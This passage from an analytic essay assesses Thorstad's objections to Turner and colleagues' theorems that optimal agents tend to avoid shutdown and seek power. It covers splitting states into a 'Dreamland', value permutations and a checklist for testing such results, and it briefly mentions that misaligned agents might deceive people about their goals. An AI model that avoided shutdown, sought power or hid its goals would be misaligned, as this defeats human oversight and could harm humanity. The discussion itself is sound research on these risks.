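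One objection is that the claim that agents would avoid shutdown is much weaker than what the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad is right that their theorems don't establish this.

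He also cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. An agent might have fewer options if there were fewer people to interact with. An agent that tends to keep an option open also won't necessarily make that option as secure as possible.

Thorstad's second objection involves deliberately splitting a state. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the small graph, replacing the lower state with 100 connected states would raise the probability that a reward function favours that option from 25% to about 97%.

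Thorstad sees a dilemma. If Dreamland works, engineers have an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The second answer seems right, but contrary to Thorstad, a defender can still count states, as long as they count only those that plausible goals distinguish. Dreamland then counts as one state, and the other options may still count as several. To count this way, the defender needs to know something about those goals.

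His third objection is that permutations of an agent's values don't motivate the agent. He gives an eight-state example in which the agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, so it prefers to shut down. If we reassign the eight values in every possible way, shutdown gives the highest long-run average in only about 19% of cases. But this agent has the original values, so the other 81% don't affect what it does. They matter only if its designers could easily have given it one of those assignments instead.

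Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that some permutations are likelier than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find. To replace equal counting with evidence, researchers would have to find out which goals training produces. Thorstad cites several authors, including Tarsney (2025), on the possibility that agents with misaligned goals might have reasons to deceive people about them. Such deception would make the evidence harder to collect, but it wouldn't justify treating all permutations as equally likely.

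*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also states the theorem narrowly, as a result about optimal policies under particular symmetries and assumptions about rewards, not as proof that deployed systems must seek power. The paper describes the theorem as relevant because it shows that seeking power can be optimal for an agent that does not value power itself.

### Checks for any generic result

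Someone who meets a claim about all or most reward functions can test it as follows:

- Check that the theorem's states can express the goals of real owners. The theorem doesn't cover an owner whose goal they can't express.
- Split one important state into ten and work out the result again, first with the agent choosing the copy, then with chance choosing, and then with one shared reward. If the answers differ, look at the dynamics to see who chooses, and find out whether anyone would reward the copies differently.
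- Add an action log. If the result disappears, state which rewards may depend on the log and give a reason that doesn't assume the conclusion.
- Find out whether "most" refers to permutations or to a probability distribution, and ask how large the majority is. "At least as many" is compatible with an even split.
- Write out the exchange of states that the proof uses. Check that the two sets of outcomes don't overlap and that randomness hasn't broken the match.
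- Check which discount factors the result covers, and whether it predicts the first move or the final outcome.
- If the claim is about a trained system, check that training can produce both kinds of behaviour. An agent that never finds the way out of a room will stay there whatever its reward.
- Compare the theorem's conclusion with the use people make of it. A proof that agents avoid one terminal state doesn't tell you how much they would do to avoid it.
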